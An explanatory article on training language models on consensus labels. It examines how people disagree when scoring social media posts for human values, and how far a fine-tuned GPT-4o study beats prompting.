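# Fine-tuning language models on consensus labels to predict how people judge subjective content

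## What is a consensus label, and when is a judgement subjective?

Much research on online speech depends on labels. Researchers may want to know how many posts in a million are hateful, or how often a feed shows people something caring, but they can't read every post. Instead, they pay people to label a few thousand and then train a computer program to label the rest in the same way. Increasingly, that program is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This works well when people agree on the labels, but they disagree on many questions that interest social scientists.

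In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to score how strongly posts express each of 19 basic human values, on a scale from 0 to 6. One post read "Not every disability is visible!" Everyone who scored it agreed that it strongly expresses concern for all people and does not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw a reminder to be humble about what we conclude from a stranger's appearance, while others saw much less humility in it, and it is hard to call either group wrong.

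A *rater* is a person who labels items. A *consensus label* is a single label that researchers make for an item by combining several raters' answers. Researchers can also get labels from a language model in two ways. In *zero-shot prompting*, they give the model only instructions, with no labelled examples or further training. In *fine-tuning*, they train an existing model further on labelled examples, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A *consensus model* is a language model fine-tuned on consensus labels. Epstein and colleagues built one from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and tested it on *held-out posts*, which they had kept out of training.

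### Six raters and one post

The table below gives invented scores from six raters, A to F, for the disability post.

| Value | A | B | C | D | E | F | Majority vote | Rounded mean | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for all people | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5: 2/6, 6: 4/6 |
| Tradition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0: 6/6 |
| Humility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0: 4/6, 5: 1/6, 6: 1/6 |

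A *majority vote* takes the most common answer. A *rounded mean* is the average rounded to the nearest whole number. For humility, the average is 11 ÷ 6 = 1.83, which rounds to 2. Both methods produce a *hard label*, a single answer used as the training target. A *soft label* is the share of raters who chose each answer.

The choice of method hardly matters for concern and tradition, but it matters a great deal for humility. The majority vote is 0, which leaves out the views of raters E and F. The rounded mean includes their scores but comes to 2, a score that no one gave. Six people who all found the post slightly humble would also produce a 2, so a model trained on the rounded mean cannot learn to tell that kind of agreement from a sharp split. The soft label preserves the split but doesn't record who gave which score. If E and F are the two who see humility in post after post, only the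 individual answers will show it. A *personalised model*, which predicts how a particular rater would label an item, has to learn from those answers.

Soft labels also need more raters than hard ones. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had workers label the relations between medical terms in sentences. The spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence. With six raters, one changed answer moves a soft label by about 17 percentage points. Epstein and colleagues had a median of six raters per post and used the rounded mean.

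### How researchers measure agreement

*Spearman correlation* runs from -1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same things. Suppose one rater scores a post 6 for caring, 4 for humility, 2 for achievement and 0 for tradition, while another gives 3, 5, 1 and 0. The first rater's ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second's is 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With n items and no ties, the formula is

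ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8.

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between a prediction and its target, in points on the rating scale. For the same two raters, the distances are 3, 1, 1 and 0, so the MAE is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 points.

The two measures can give opposite results. A rater who gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 ranks the four values in the same order as the rater who gave 6, 4, 2 and 0, so their correlation is 1. Yet the MAE between them is 1.5, worse than before. Epstein and colleagues chose Spearman as their main measure partly because some people use the top of a scale freely and others hardly ever do, and this difference doesn't affect a rank correlation. Spearman also suits a theory in which values matter relative to one another.

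Spearman correlation works rather badly for posts that express few values. If two raters each give 18 zeros and a single 1, but put the 1 on different values, they nearly agree that the post expresses nothing. The MAE between them is about 0.1 points, yet their Spearman correlation is slightly below zero. If both raters give 19 zeros, the correlation is undefined, and Epstein and colleagues had to leave such pairs out even though the agreement is perfect. They therefore advise against reading their correlations as absolute grades. A correlation of 0.3 is informative mainly when compared with another from the same posts.

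*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement among any number of raters, corrected for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If 90% of all answers are "no", two people answering at random in those proportions will disagree only 18% of the time. Raters who disagree on 10% of items then have an alpha of about 1 − 10 ÷ 18 = 0.44, even though they agree on 90%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports an example from relabelling texts from 14 political science studies. Its three raters agreed 90% of the time on average about whether a text dealt with commercial issues, but alpha was 0.37. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025)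 still advises against plain percentages, and recommends alpha when different raters see different items, as is usual with crowdsourcing.

Researchers can also measure agreement on individual items. A *high-agreement item* is one whose raters gave the same or similar answers by some stated measure. What counts as high depends on the measure and the cut-off.

Three more measures are common for yes-or-no labels. *Precision* is the share of the items a model flags that have the label. *Recall* is the share of the items with the label that the model flags. For example, 16 posts might have the consensus label "hateful". If a model flags 10 posts and 8 of them are among those 16, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.62 here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

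Saying that an item "really carries the label" assumes that someone has already decided which answer is right. Epstein and colleagues checked an automatic filter for incomprehensible posts against the majority vote of three raters and got a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.70. When they tested the same filter only on posts where all three raters had agreed, precision rose to 0.81 and recall barely changed.

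### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when people get tired, misread a sentence or rush to get paid. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and found that a few busy people could produce most of the labels on a job. If one of them is careless, many of the labels can be wrong. Attention checks and asking more people both catch some of these errors.

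Other disagreement comes from unclear instructions. Nakamura and colleagues started with an alpha of about 0.27 on one of their 14 tasks, which concerned the domestic politics of a foreign adversary. They then wrote fuller rules, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and labelled the same texts again. Alpha rose to 0.64. The raters were the three authors, who had already seen the texts and had written the new rules, so the increase probably overstates the effect of those rules. But most of the recent language models they tested did not have that advantage, and their labels also moved closer to the human ones under the new rules, so much of the original disagreement must have come from the instructions.

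Aroyo and Welty argue that very detailed labelling instructions can remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force people to give answers they do not believe. Their example is a guide that told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counts as saying that she is located in the capital. Kraus and Kroll recount a case in which researchers classifying violence on television pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would have agreed with.

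The remaining disagreement comes from real differences in interpretation. Another post in the Epstein study was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater took it as a story about gratitude to those who inspire us, and so about caring and dependability. Another wrote that it was about the player's success. Both had read the post attentively and could support their interpretation with something in it. Agreement was low even though Epstein and colleagues had trained their raters and made them pass a short test first, and the raters' own values predicted some of their answers. A *minority reading* is an interpretation that fewer raters hold than the consensus but that, unlike a slip, is defensible.

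*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) lists the person, the item and the context as sources of disagreement. Context includes the fact that the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. This scheme helps identify where a disagreement comes from, but the division into carelessness, unclear instructions and real differences is more useful for deciding what to do about it, because only the first two need fixing.

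A judgement is more subjective the more raters have to draw on their own feelings, experience and beliefs to make it. Kraus and Kroll describe a scale that begins with things anyone can observe, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document. Further along are tasks that a good guide can define but not settle, such as saying what an unclear picture shows. At the far end are questions such as whether a remark is sexist. Raters of the disability post were doing one task on one post, yet they were unanimous about tradition and divided about humility. Calling the whole task subjective is too coarse when only particular pairings of a post with a question are difficult.

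Whether a judgement is treated as subjective also depends partly on the researcher's purpose. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) relays a distinction between prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply one fixed policy and set aside their own views, and descriptive labelling, which invites those views. Prescriptive labelling suits a platform enforcing its hate speech rules, but a researcher asking what people find hateful needs descriptive labelling, because training raters to agree would remove the differences the researcher wants to study.

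### One right answer, or several perspectives

How to choose a label depends on what a label is, and researchers disagree about that. On the older view, each rater's answer is a noisy measurement of one right answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave this view its standard statistical form. The paper deals with patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may never be known. Its method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as a majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate how often each observer errs, then uses those error rates to weight the observers' answers and make a better guess. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

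Snow and colleagues measured each worker's reliability against a small set of expert labels. In the simplest form of the model, for yes-or-no questions, a worker's vote has the weight log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)). With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time has 0.4, and one who guesses at random has zero. One worker with 90% accuracy therefore outvotes five with 60%. A fuller version of this weighting improved on majority voting by about 4 percentage points on one task and 3 on another.

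Using the majority label works well for questions with a right answer. Snow and colleagues asked workers which sense of "president" a text used, in 177 cases. The majority differed from the expert label only once. The experts had wrongly marked a sentence about the Egyptian president as being about a company head, and the workers voted nine to one against that label.

In the same study, people also scored headlines for emotions. On average, it took four workers to match one expert, a result that made crowd labels respectable. But the experts did not agree very well with each other. For anger, one expert's scores correlated at only 0.46 with the average of the other experts' scores. Averaging more people's scores gives a steadier number whether or not there is a correct score.

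On the newer view, a label records a perspective. Aroyo and Welty call the assumption of a single correct interpretation a myth, and treat disagreement as information about the item. Their raters all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses a "treats" relation. They disagreed about a sentence saying that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. That disagreement reflects the fact that the second sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that someone must be wrong. She accepts majority votes on questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to them on whether a comment is toxic. Basile and colleagues extend the objection to testing, arguing that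 when researchers discard contested items, models score better but researchers learn less about how hard the task is.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every set of reference labels is a human construction, including those that come from instruments and experts. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous". This was a sensible safety precaution, but people using the dataset can't tell which mushrooms are known to be poisonous.

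The newer view also has a weakness, which its supporters admit. If every answer is a valid perspective, so is one from a rater who wasn't paying attention. Kraus and Kroll object to keeping every label for this reason, and Plank lists separating errors from real variation as an open problem. The statistical approach does separate them, but by assuming that there is one true answer and that raters err independently. Given the humility scores in the table, it would tend to treat E and F as unreliable and give their votes less weight on the next post.

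The scores for a single post aren't enough to tell whether that is fair, but a record of how each rater answered many other items helps. Aroyo and Welty compare each worker with the crowd and with every other worker. They mark a worker as low quality only if that person keeps disagreeing with the crowd and generally agrees with nobody else either. E and F would probably pass because they agree with each other, but a rater who held a defensible reading that nobody shared would not.

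## How is a model fine-tuned on consensus labels?

The posts in the Epstein study came from real feeds on X. In May 2024, Epstein and colleagues recruited 281 American users through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies. They set quotas for age, ethnicity, gender and party so that the group would resemble the US population. They fell 17 people short among those aged 55 and over, so they later took extra posts from other older participants. Each participant installed a browser extension that downloaded posts from their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows.

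The extension collected 265,442 posts. The researchers removed duplicates, posts without English text, and posts that they could not show publicly or in context, which left 142,652. GPT-4o then scored how comprehensible each post was from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept only the posts that scored 3, about 63%. A second GPT-4o filter removed 1,937 posts with sexual, violent or derogatory content. This last step also involved judgement. When two of the researchers checked 200 posts, they agreed with each other slightly less than either agreed with GPT-4o, after correcting for chance.

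This left 87,446 posts, far too many for people to rate. A random sample would have contained few examples of the rarer values, so GPT-4o also gave each post a rough score on all 19 values. For each user and value, the researchers tried to draw one post that GPT-4o had scored 4 or higher, which gave them 5,227 posts.

GPT-4o therefore helped to choose the posts on which the researchers later tested it. Posts that are easy to understand and seem full of values are overrepresented, although Epstein and colleagues call the posts representative of real users' feeds. The preselection, which GPT-4o did before any fine-tuning, was also very rough. Human raters gave the posts it had picked for preservation of nature an average score of 3.08 on that value, compared with 0.47 for the other posts. For achievement, the averages were 1.25 and 0.52. For humility, they were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference small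 enough to be chance.

### Nineteen values and 1,079 raters

The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that hold across situations and guide people's lives. His 1992 version had 10 values, and a 2012 revision divided them into 19. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The values form four broad groups: openness to change (e.g. stimulation), self-enhancement (e.g. achievement), conservation (e.g. tradition) and self-transcendence (e.g. tolerance).

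Some of the definitions are narrower than the words' everyday meanings. In the instructions for GPT-4o, caring meant devotion to members of one's own group, while concern for all people was a separate value. Humility meant recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. A reminder not to judge strangers by their appearance hardly counts as humility by that definition, so some raters who saw humility in the disability post may have used the everyday meaning. The instructions also counted a post as reflecting a value even if it opposed that value, so an attack on tradition would score high on tradition.

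The researchers recruited a second group to rate the posts. Of the 1,276 people who started, 153 failed the attention checks or dropped out. The final data come from 1,079 people, who each rated 30 randomly chosen posts in about an hour. This produced 32,370 annotations on 5,211 posts. Each annotation is one person's scores for one post on all 19 values, so the dataset contains more than 600,000 individual scores.

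The raters first practised on four made-up posts and could not continue until they had chosen the right answers. They then rated four more posts with clear answers, and anyone who got fewer than two right had to leave. This was a low bar, because someone guessing at random would pass 69% of the time if rating each post meant answering one yes-or-no question.

Instead of rating every post on all 19 scales, raters started with broad categories, such as whether the post was about outcomes for oneself or for others, and opened only the branches they thought the post expressed. This saved time, but a single "no" to a broad category ruled out several values at once. Two raters who disagree about a broad category can therefore end up disagreeing about everything below it. The procedure also helps explain why so many scores are 0.

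### From seven raters to one training example

Epstein and colleagues used 3,715 posts for training and 1,496 for testing. They split the data by post, not by rater, so the same people rated posts in both sets. The test therefore shows how well the model does on new posts rated by the same group of people.

For fine-tuning, the researchers randomly chose 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each. They calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of raters on a post and averaged these correlations to get the post's agreement score. They kept the 600 posts with the highest scores and used the rounded mean of the ratings as the label for each value.

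The disability post shows how this works. The invented table above had six raters, one too few, so let a seventh rater, G, give it 6 for concern for all people and 0 for humility and tradition. Suppose also that everyone gives 0 to the 16 values that the table leaves out. Seven raters make 21 pairs:

- A, B, C, D and G all put concern first and tie everything else at 0, so the ten pairs among them have a correlation of 1.
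- E and F both tie concern and humility at the top, so their correlation is also 1.
- The other ten pairs each contain one person who saw humility and one who didn't. Their correlation is 0.69. (With ties, Spearman is the ordinary correlation between the ranks, and tied values share their average rank.)

The agreement score is (11 × 1 + 10 × 0.69) ÷ 21 = 0.85. The average agreement between two raters in the real data was 0.20, so this post would almost certainly be among the top 600. Its label would be 6 for concern (40 ÷ 7 = 5.7), 2 for humility (11 ÷ 7 = 1.6) and 0 for the other 17 values.

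A high-agreement item in this study can still contain a sharp disagreement about one value, because the agreement score covers all 19 values together and agreement on the other 18 outweighs the split.

Unless the researchers made an exception, the selection also kept posts that express no values out of the training set, because the correlation between two sets of zeros is undefined.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives the usual reason for wanting agreement in training data, which is that a model's performance is probably limited by how much the people who made the examples agree. If they agreed on only 70% of the answers, the model would be unlikely to do better than 70%. But dropping contested posts raises agreement only in the training data, and the test posts in the Epstein study were as contested as before.

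### Did the model train on the test posts?

The test is fair only if the model did not train on the test posts, and the description of the method is ambiguous about this. Epstein and colleagues write that the test posts were unseen and that they used the remaining 3,715 for training. But they also write that the 1,000 candidates came from their dataset of 5,211 posts, which includes the test posts. The version they published in May 2026 repeats both statements. If the candidates did come from all 5,211 posts, about 172 of the 600 training posts (600 × 1,496 ÷ 5,211) were also test posts, which is 11.5% of the test set.

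Loose wording seems more likely than a leak. Since the researchers assigned posts to raters at random, about 42% of posts should have more than six ratings. That is nearly 1,600 of the 3,715 training posts, enough to draw 1,000 from without using the test set.

A leak also couldn't explain the whole benefit of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation with individual raters by 0.13 compared with zero-shot prompting. If the 11.5% of posts that may have leaked produced that whole gain, the correlation for each would have had to rise by about 1.1, which is impossible if it starts above zero. A leak could still have inflated the average slightly. An extra gain of 0.3 on each leaked post, for example, would raise it by about 0.03. Only a list of the training posts would show whether any leaked.

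### What the model learns from a label

To fine-tune GPT-4o, a researcher uploads a file of examples to OpenAI, each with a prompt and the desired answer. For the disability post, the prompt would contain the rating instructions and the post's text, and the answer would list the 19 scores. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, so 600 is ample.

Training costs much less than paying people to rate the content. In August 2024, fine-tuning GPT‑4o cost $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). At that price, one pass through 600 examples of 1,500 tokens each costs about $22. Paying 1,079 raters $15 each costs about $16,000.

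A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that is actually in the example, using a measure called *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct token).

If the consensus label for humility is 2 and the model gives "2" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3 (using natural logarithms). If the model gives it 50%, the loss is 0.7. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

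This loss treats the scores as words, so it ignores how far apart they are. When the label is 2, a model that puts its remaining probability on 3 gets the same loss as one that puts it on 6. The model can learn that 3 is nearly right only from its earlier training or from the pattern of labels across many posts.

Epstein and colleagues report a "final error" of 0.0722 after 600 steps. A step is one update of the weights, so 600 steps could mean one pass through the 600 posts, one at a time, or two passes in pairs. If the error is the average loss per token, as seems likely, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 93%. This overstates how well it predicted the scores, because much of each answer probably consists of punctuation and the names of the values, which are easy to predict. If, for example, one token in ten is a score and the others contribute no loss, the loss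 per score is 0.72 and the typical probability of the correct score is only 49%. A low training error is also no evidence that the model will predict well on new posts, which is what the held-out posts test.

### Why consensus labels are sharper than people's answers

A single hard label pushes the model towards one answer. Over many examples, the pushes balance out. Suppose that the model can't tell a group of posts apart, and that 65% of them have the label "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

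−0.65 × log(q) − 0.35 × log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.65. So training on hard labels does not have to make a model certain. With enough data, its probabilities move towards the shares of the labels in the training set. The trouble is that the share of consensus labels that say "yes" is different from the share of people who say "yes".

Imagine posts on which each rater independently says "yes" with a probability of 0.65. A model trained on the individual answers should learn 0.65. If five people rate each post and the majority decides, the label is "yes" whenever three, four or five of them say so:

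10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ = 0.336 + 0.312 + 0.116 = 0.764.

Suppose the researchers keep only the posts on which all five agree. All five say "yes" on 11.6% of posts (0.65⁵) and "no" on 0.5% (0.35⁵). The share of "yes" among the remaining posts is 11.6 ÷ 12.1 = 0.96.

| Labels used for training | Probability of "yes" that the model should learn |
|---|---|
| Individual answers | 0.65 |
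| Majority of five raters | 0.76 |
| Majority of fifteen raters | 0.89 |
| Only posts on which all five raters agree | 0.96 |

In the last row, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to labels that one person in three would reject. Asking more people makes the majority label more reliable, but it also moves the model's probabilities further from the share of people who would choose each label.

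The size of the effect depends on how much people disagree about each post. The example assumes people are split on every post. If 65% of the posts instead got a "yes" from everyone and the rest got a "no" from everyone, all four numbers in the table would be 0.65. Real collections of posts fall between these two cases, so consensus labels distort a model's confidence most on the posts that divide people.

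Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out this effect for simple statistical models that answer yes or no. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% turn out to be "yes". They proved that a model trained on all the individual answers becomes calibrated to a single rater's answer if it correctly describes how people label. A model trained on majority votes instead becomes roughly calibrated to the majority's answer. Its log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), are too large for a single rater's answer by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of raters, so having four times as many raters roughly doubles the exaggeration. In their experiments on real data, models trained on majority votes were also poorly calibrated and made more classification errors than models trained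 on all the individual answers.

Cheng and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to train on majority votes. When the statistical model misdescribes the raters, training on individual answers loses much of its advantage, while training on majority votes keeps improving as raters are added. But the theory assumes that all raters apply the same underlying rule and differ only through noise. That assumption fits the older view of labels, in which there is one right answer, better than it fits a dispute about humility.

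On a scale from 0 to 6, averaging can also produce scores that no rater gave. Suppose that on many similar posts, each rater has a 2 in 7 chance of seeing strong humility and scoring it 6, and otherwise gives 0. The rounded mean of seven raters will be 1, 2 or 3 on about 88% of these posts. A model trained on the rounded means would therefore learn to put about 88% of its probability on those scores, while a model trained on the individual answers would learn to put 71% on 0 and 29% on 6.

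In the yes-or-no example, the most likely answer is "yes" in every row of the table, so a researcher who needs only that answer can ignore all of this. It does matter if the researcher reads the model's probabilities as the share of people who would agree, or uses low confidence to find contested posts.

### Who can still fine-tune GPT-4o?

Most outside users can no longer repeat the Epstein study's training through OpenAI. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organizations that had never used it. In July, it stopped new training by organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and all their fine-tuned versions, although some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that date. OpenAI's fine-tuning advice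 lists only versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so customers cannot fine-tune a newer model instead.

OpenAI's reason is that newer models follow instructions much better, which makes prompting cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, according to an email to developers quoted on the blog of the software company Tessl. This is a good reason when the task can be written as instructions, but less obviously so when the aim is to match how a particular crowd judges humility, since instructions may not capture the crowd's habits.

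Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own service, has kept GPT-4o training open to current customers for longer (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers can also fine-tune such models on their own computers and keep the result for as long as they like.

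## Does fine-tuning match people better than prompting the same model?

Fine-tuning GPT-4o matched people better than prompting it in the Epstein study. With zero-shot prompting, the model agreed with raters less than they agreed with one another, and fine-tuning raised its agreement above that level.

| Source of the scores | Average Spearman correlation with an individual rater | MAE against the consensus |
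|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-4o | 0.165 | Not reported |
| Another rater | 0.201 | 1.113 |
| Consensus of the other raters | 0.260 | – |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 | 0.763 |

Epstein and colleagues compared GPT-4o's performance with the agreement between two people. Zero-shot GPT-4o did 18% worse and fine-tuned GPT-4o did 46% better, so fine-tuning raised the correlation by 78%. Both differences from the human figure were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each). The correlation with the consensus rises as more people contribute to it, and the researchers equate the fine-tuned model's correlation of 0.294 with that of the average of eight or more other people. A personalised model did better, at 0.334.

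The fine-tuned model's scores were also 31% closer to the consensus than a typical rater's, measured by mean absolute error (MAE). But there is no MAE for zero-shot GPT-4o, overall or for any single value. GPT-4o may already have been closer to the consensus than a typical rater before training, so the MAE results don't show what fine-tuning added.

### Rare values look easy

The errors varied a great deal between values. Raters were furthest from the consensus on caring and humility, and closest on personal security and dominance.

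| Value | MAE of one rater | MAE of fine-tuned GPT-4o | Estimated MAE of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.03 | 1.24 to 2.55 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 0.97 | 1.35 to 1.43 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.63 |

The last column gives the estimated error of a model that ignored the post and answered 0 every time. Because no score is below 0, this error would equal the average score that raters gave. For each value, Epstein and colleagues report one average for posts that GPT-4o had scored 4 or higher on that value during preselection and another for the remaining posts. The average for all posts must lie between these two, although rounding the consensus could shift it a little.

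For dominance, always answering 0 would beat the fine-tuned model whatever the mix of posts. Raters hardly ever saw dominance, even in posts that GPT-4o had picked for it, so the model's low error mostly reflects how rare dominance is. Raters saw humility often, however, and the fine-tuned model was much closer to their ratings than always answering 0 would be.

Averaged over all 19 values, raters gave 1.57 to the posts that GPT-4o had scored highly on a value and 0.72 to the others. Always answering 0 would therefore have an MAE of about 0.81 if one post in ten had a high score on a typical value, and 0.89 if one in five did. Either error is only slightly worse than the fine-tuned model's 0.763 and much better than the typical rater's 1.113, so one person is a rather weak standard of comparison. However, the fine-tuned model can rank a post's values, which always answering 0 cannot do.

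### A prompted classifier on the same data

A related study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes close to filling the gap in the MAE results. The researchers built a system that reorders a person's X feed according to the values they want to see more or less of, using GPT-4o without fine-tuning to score the posts. They checked its scores on posts from the Epstein dataset with at least four raters each (4,562 according to the main text, 4,503 according to the appendix). GPT-4o's MAE was 0.95, compared with 1.07 for individual raters.

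So a prompted GPT-4o also came closer to the consensus than one person did. Its error was 11% lower than a rater's, while the fine-tuned model's was 31% lower. It is tempting to credit fine-tuning with the difference, but the two studies differ in several ways:

- The feed classifier was not zero-shot. Its prompt included two posts that the researchers had scored themselves, which makes this *few-shot prompting*: the model sees a few labelled examples but its weights don't change.
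- The classifier's instructions counted only support for a value, whereas Epstein and colleagues counted opposition too. A post attacking tradition should get 0 from the classifier but could get a high score from raters.
- The classifier received images and link descriptions as well as text.
- Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the classifier with the exact mean of the ratings. Epstein and colleagues compared their model with the rounded mean.

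Rounding the raters' mean can considerably lower a model's measured error. If the mean is 1.6 and a model answers 2, its error is 0.4 against the exact mean and 0 against the rounded one. If a model gave the rounded score half the time and the exact means were spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding would lower its MAE by about 0.125, two-thirds of the difference between 0.95 and 0.763. The real effect is probably smaller, because many means are exactly 0 and rounding doesn't change those. The figures are consistent with a real benefit from fine-tuning but don't show how large it is.

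On humility, the classifier's MAE was 1.41, about what it would get by always answering 0. Both examples in its prompt gave humility a 0, which may have encouraged this. Its definition of humility was only "being humble", so the everyday meaning of the word was not enough to make GPT-4o agree with the raters. The classifier did worse than individual raters on three values. In the detailed results these are stimulation, achievement and personal security, but the main text lists hedonism instead of personal security.

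### Better judgement or better habits?

Fine-tuning could have improved GPT-4o's scores in two ways. The model may have learned to predict what people see in a given post, or it may have learned the raters' general habits, such as how often they answer 0 and which values they tend to find in almost any post.

Spearman correlation ignores how much of the scale someone uses, so it rules out part of the second explanation. But a habit of scoring one particular value high or low does change the ranking. Suppose GPT-4o gives a post 5 for dominance and 3 for humility. Raters gave an average of only 0.47 for dominance to posts that GPT-4o had scored 4 or higher on it, and 1.35 for humility to posts that GPT-4o had scored below 4 on it. A model that had learned only these averages would rank humility above dominance, and so would probably agree with more raters without interpreting the post any better.

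A model could give every post the same list of scores, with caring and humility near the top and personal security at the bottom, and still correlate positively with raters on average. Epstein and colleagues do not report how well such a list would do.

The form that raters filled in may explain some of their habits. It placed humility in a branch about concern for the welfare of others, so raters who opened that branch because a post seemed caring were then asked about humility too. This could be one reason they found humility so often. Fine-tuning would teach GPT-4o to imitate this effect, but nothing in the researchers' published zero-shot instructions would lead it to do so.

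Other studies suggest that raters' habits matter. *Rating the Raters* (2026) statistically separates how hateful a text is from how readily each rater flags hate speech. All the language models in that study flagged it more readily than the median human rater. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares ways of predicting ratings on five datasets, which include ratings of offensiveness, politeness and toxicity. Meta's LLaMA with zero-shot prompting did worst on all five. The paper attributes this to the model not having learned how people in each dataset turned texts into ratings. Fine-tuning helped substantially.

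*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting. The task was to categorize German survey answers about why people take part in surveys. A fine-tuned GPT model reached a macro F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores) of 0.87, 16 points above few-shot prompting. Much of the gain came from the categories for answers that gave no substantive reason. Sorting those answers probably depends more on knowing the coders' conventions than on understanding what people meant.

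Testing a model within a group where a habit can't help its score can help separate habits from judgement. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) applies this test to a different task, predicting how well reading questions separate stronger students from weaker ones. Four labelled examples raised GPT-5.5's overall correlation with the true values from 0.13 to 0.26, but its correlation among questions at the same level of difficulty fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The examples taught the model about the scale and the differences between levels, but did not make it better at comparing questions within a level.

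The equivalent test for the Epstein study would check, one value at a time, whether the model ranks posts in the same order as people do. A tendency to find humility in every post would not improve that ranking. Epstein and colleagues plot correlations for each value before and after fine-tuning, but they show them as shades of colour without numbers, and their main result combines the two kinds of improvement.

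### The missing controls

Three further comparisons would show much more clearly where the gain came from.

The study did not test fine-tuning GPT-4o on 600 posts drawn at random from the 1,000 candidates, instead of the 600 with the highest agreement. Random posts might have improved the model as much or more. Without that comparison, the study is evidence for training on consensus labels but not for choosing high-agreement items. At roughly $22 per run, the extra training would have cost very little compared with the ratings.

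Another test is few-shot prompting with examples scored by the raters. The feed classifier doesn't provide this test because the researchers scored its two examples themselves. The benefit of examples seems to depend on how well the model does without them. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judged whether sentences were subjective. With a basic prompt, it called far too many sentences subjective and had a macro F1 of 0.54. A longer prompt based on the human raters' guidelines raised this to 0.66, and six random examples raised it to 0.76. Twelve examples did no better than six.

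By contrast, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that adding examples to the prompt barely helped GPT-4o label the moral verdicts in online comments. Its Spearman correlation was already 0.78 with zero-shot prompting, which left little room for improvement, and rose only to 0.79 with 14 examples. GPT-4o had far more room to improve on values, where its correlation was 0.165, so examples could plausibly have helped there.

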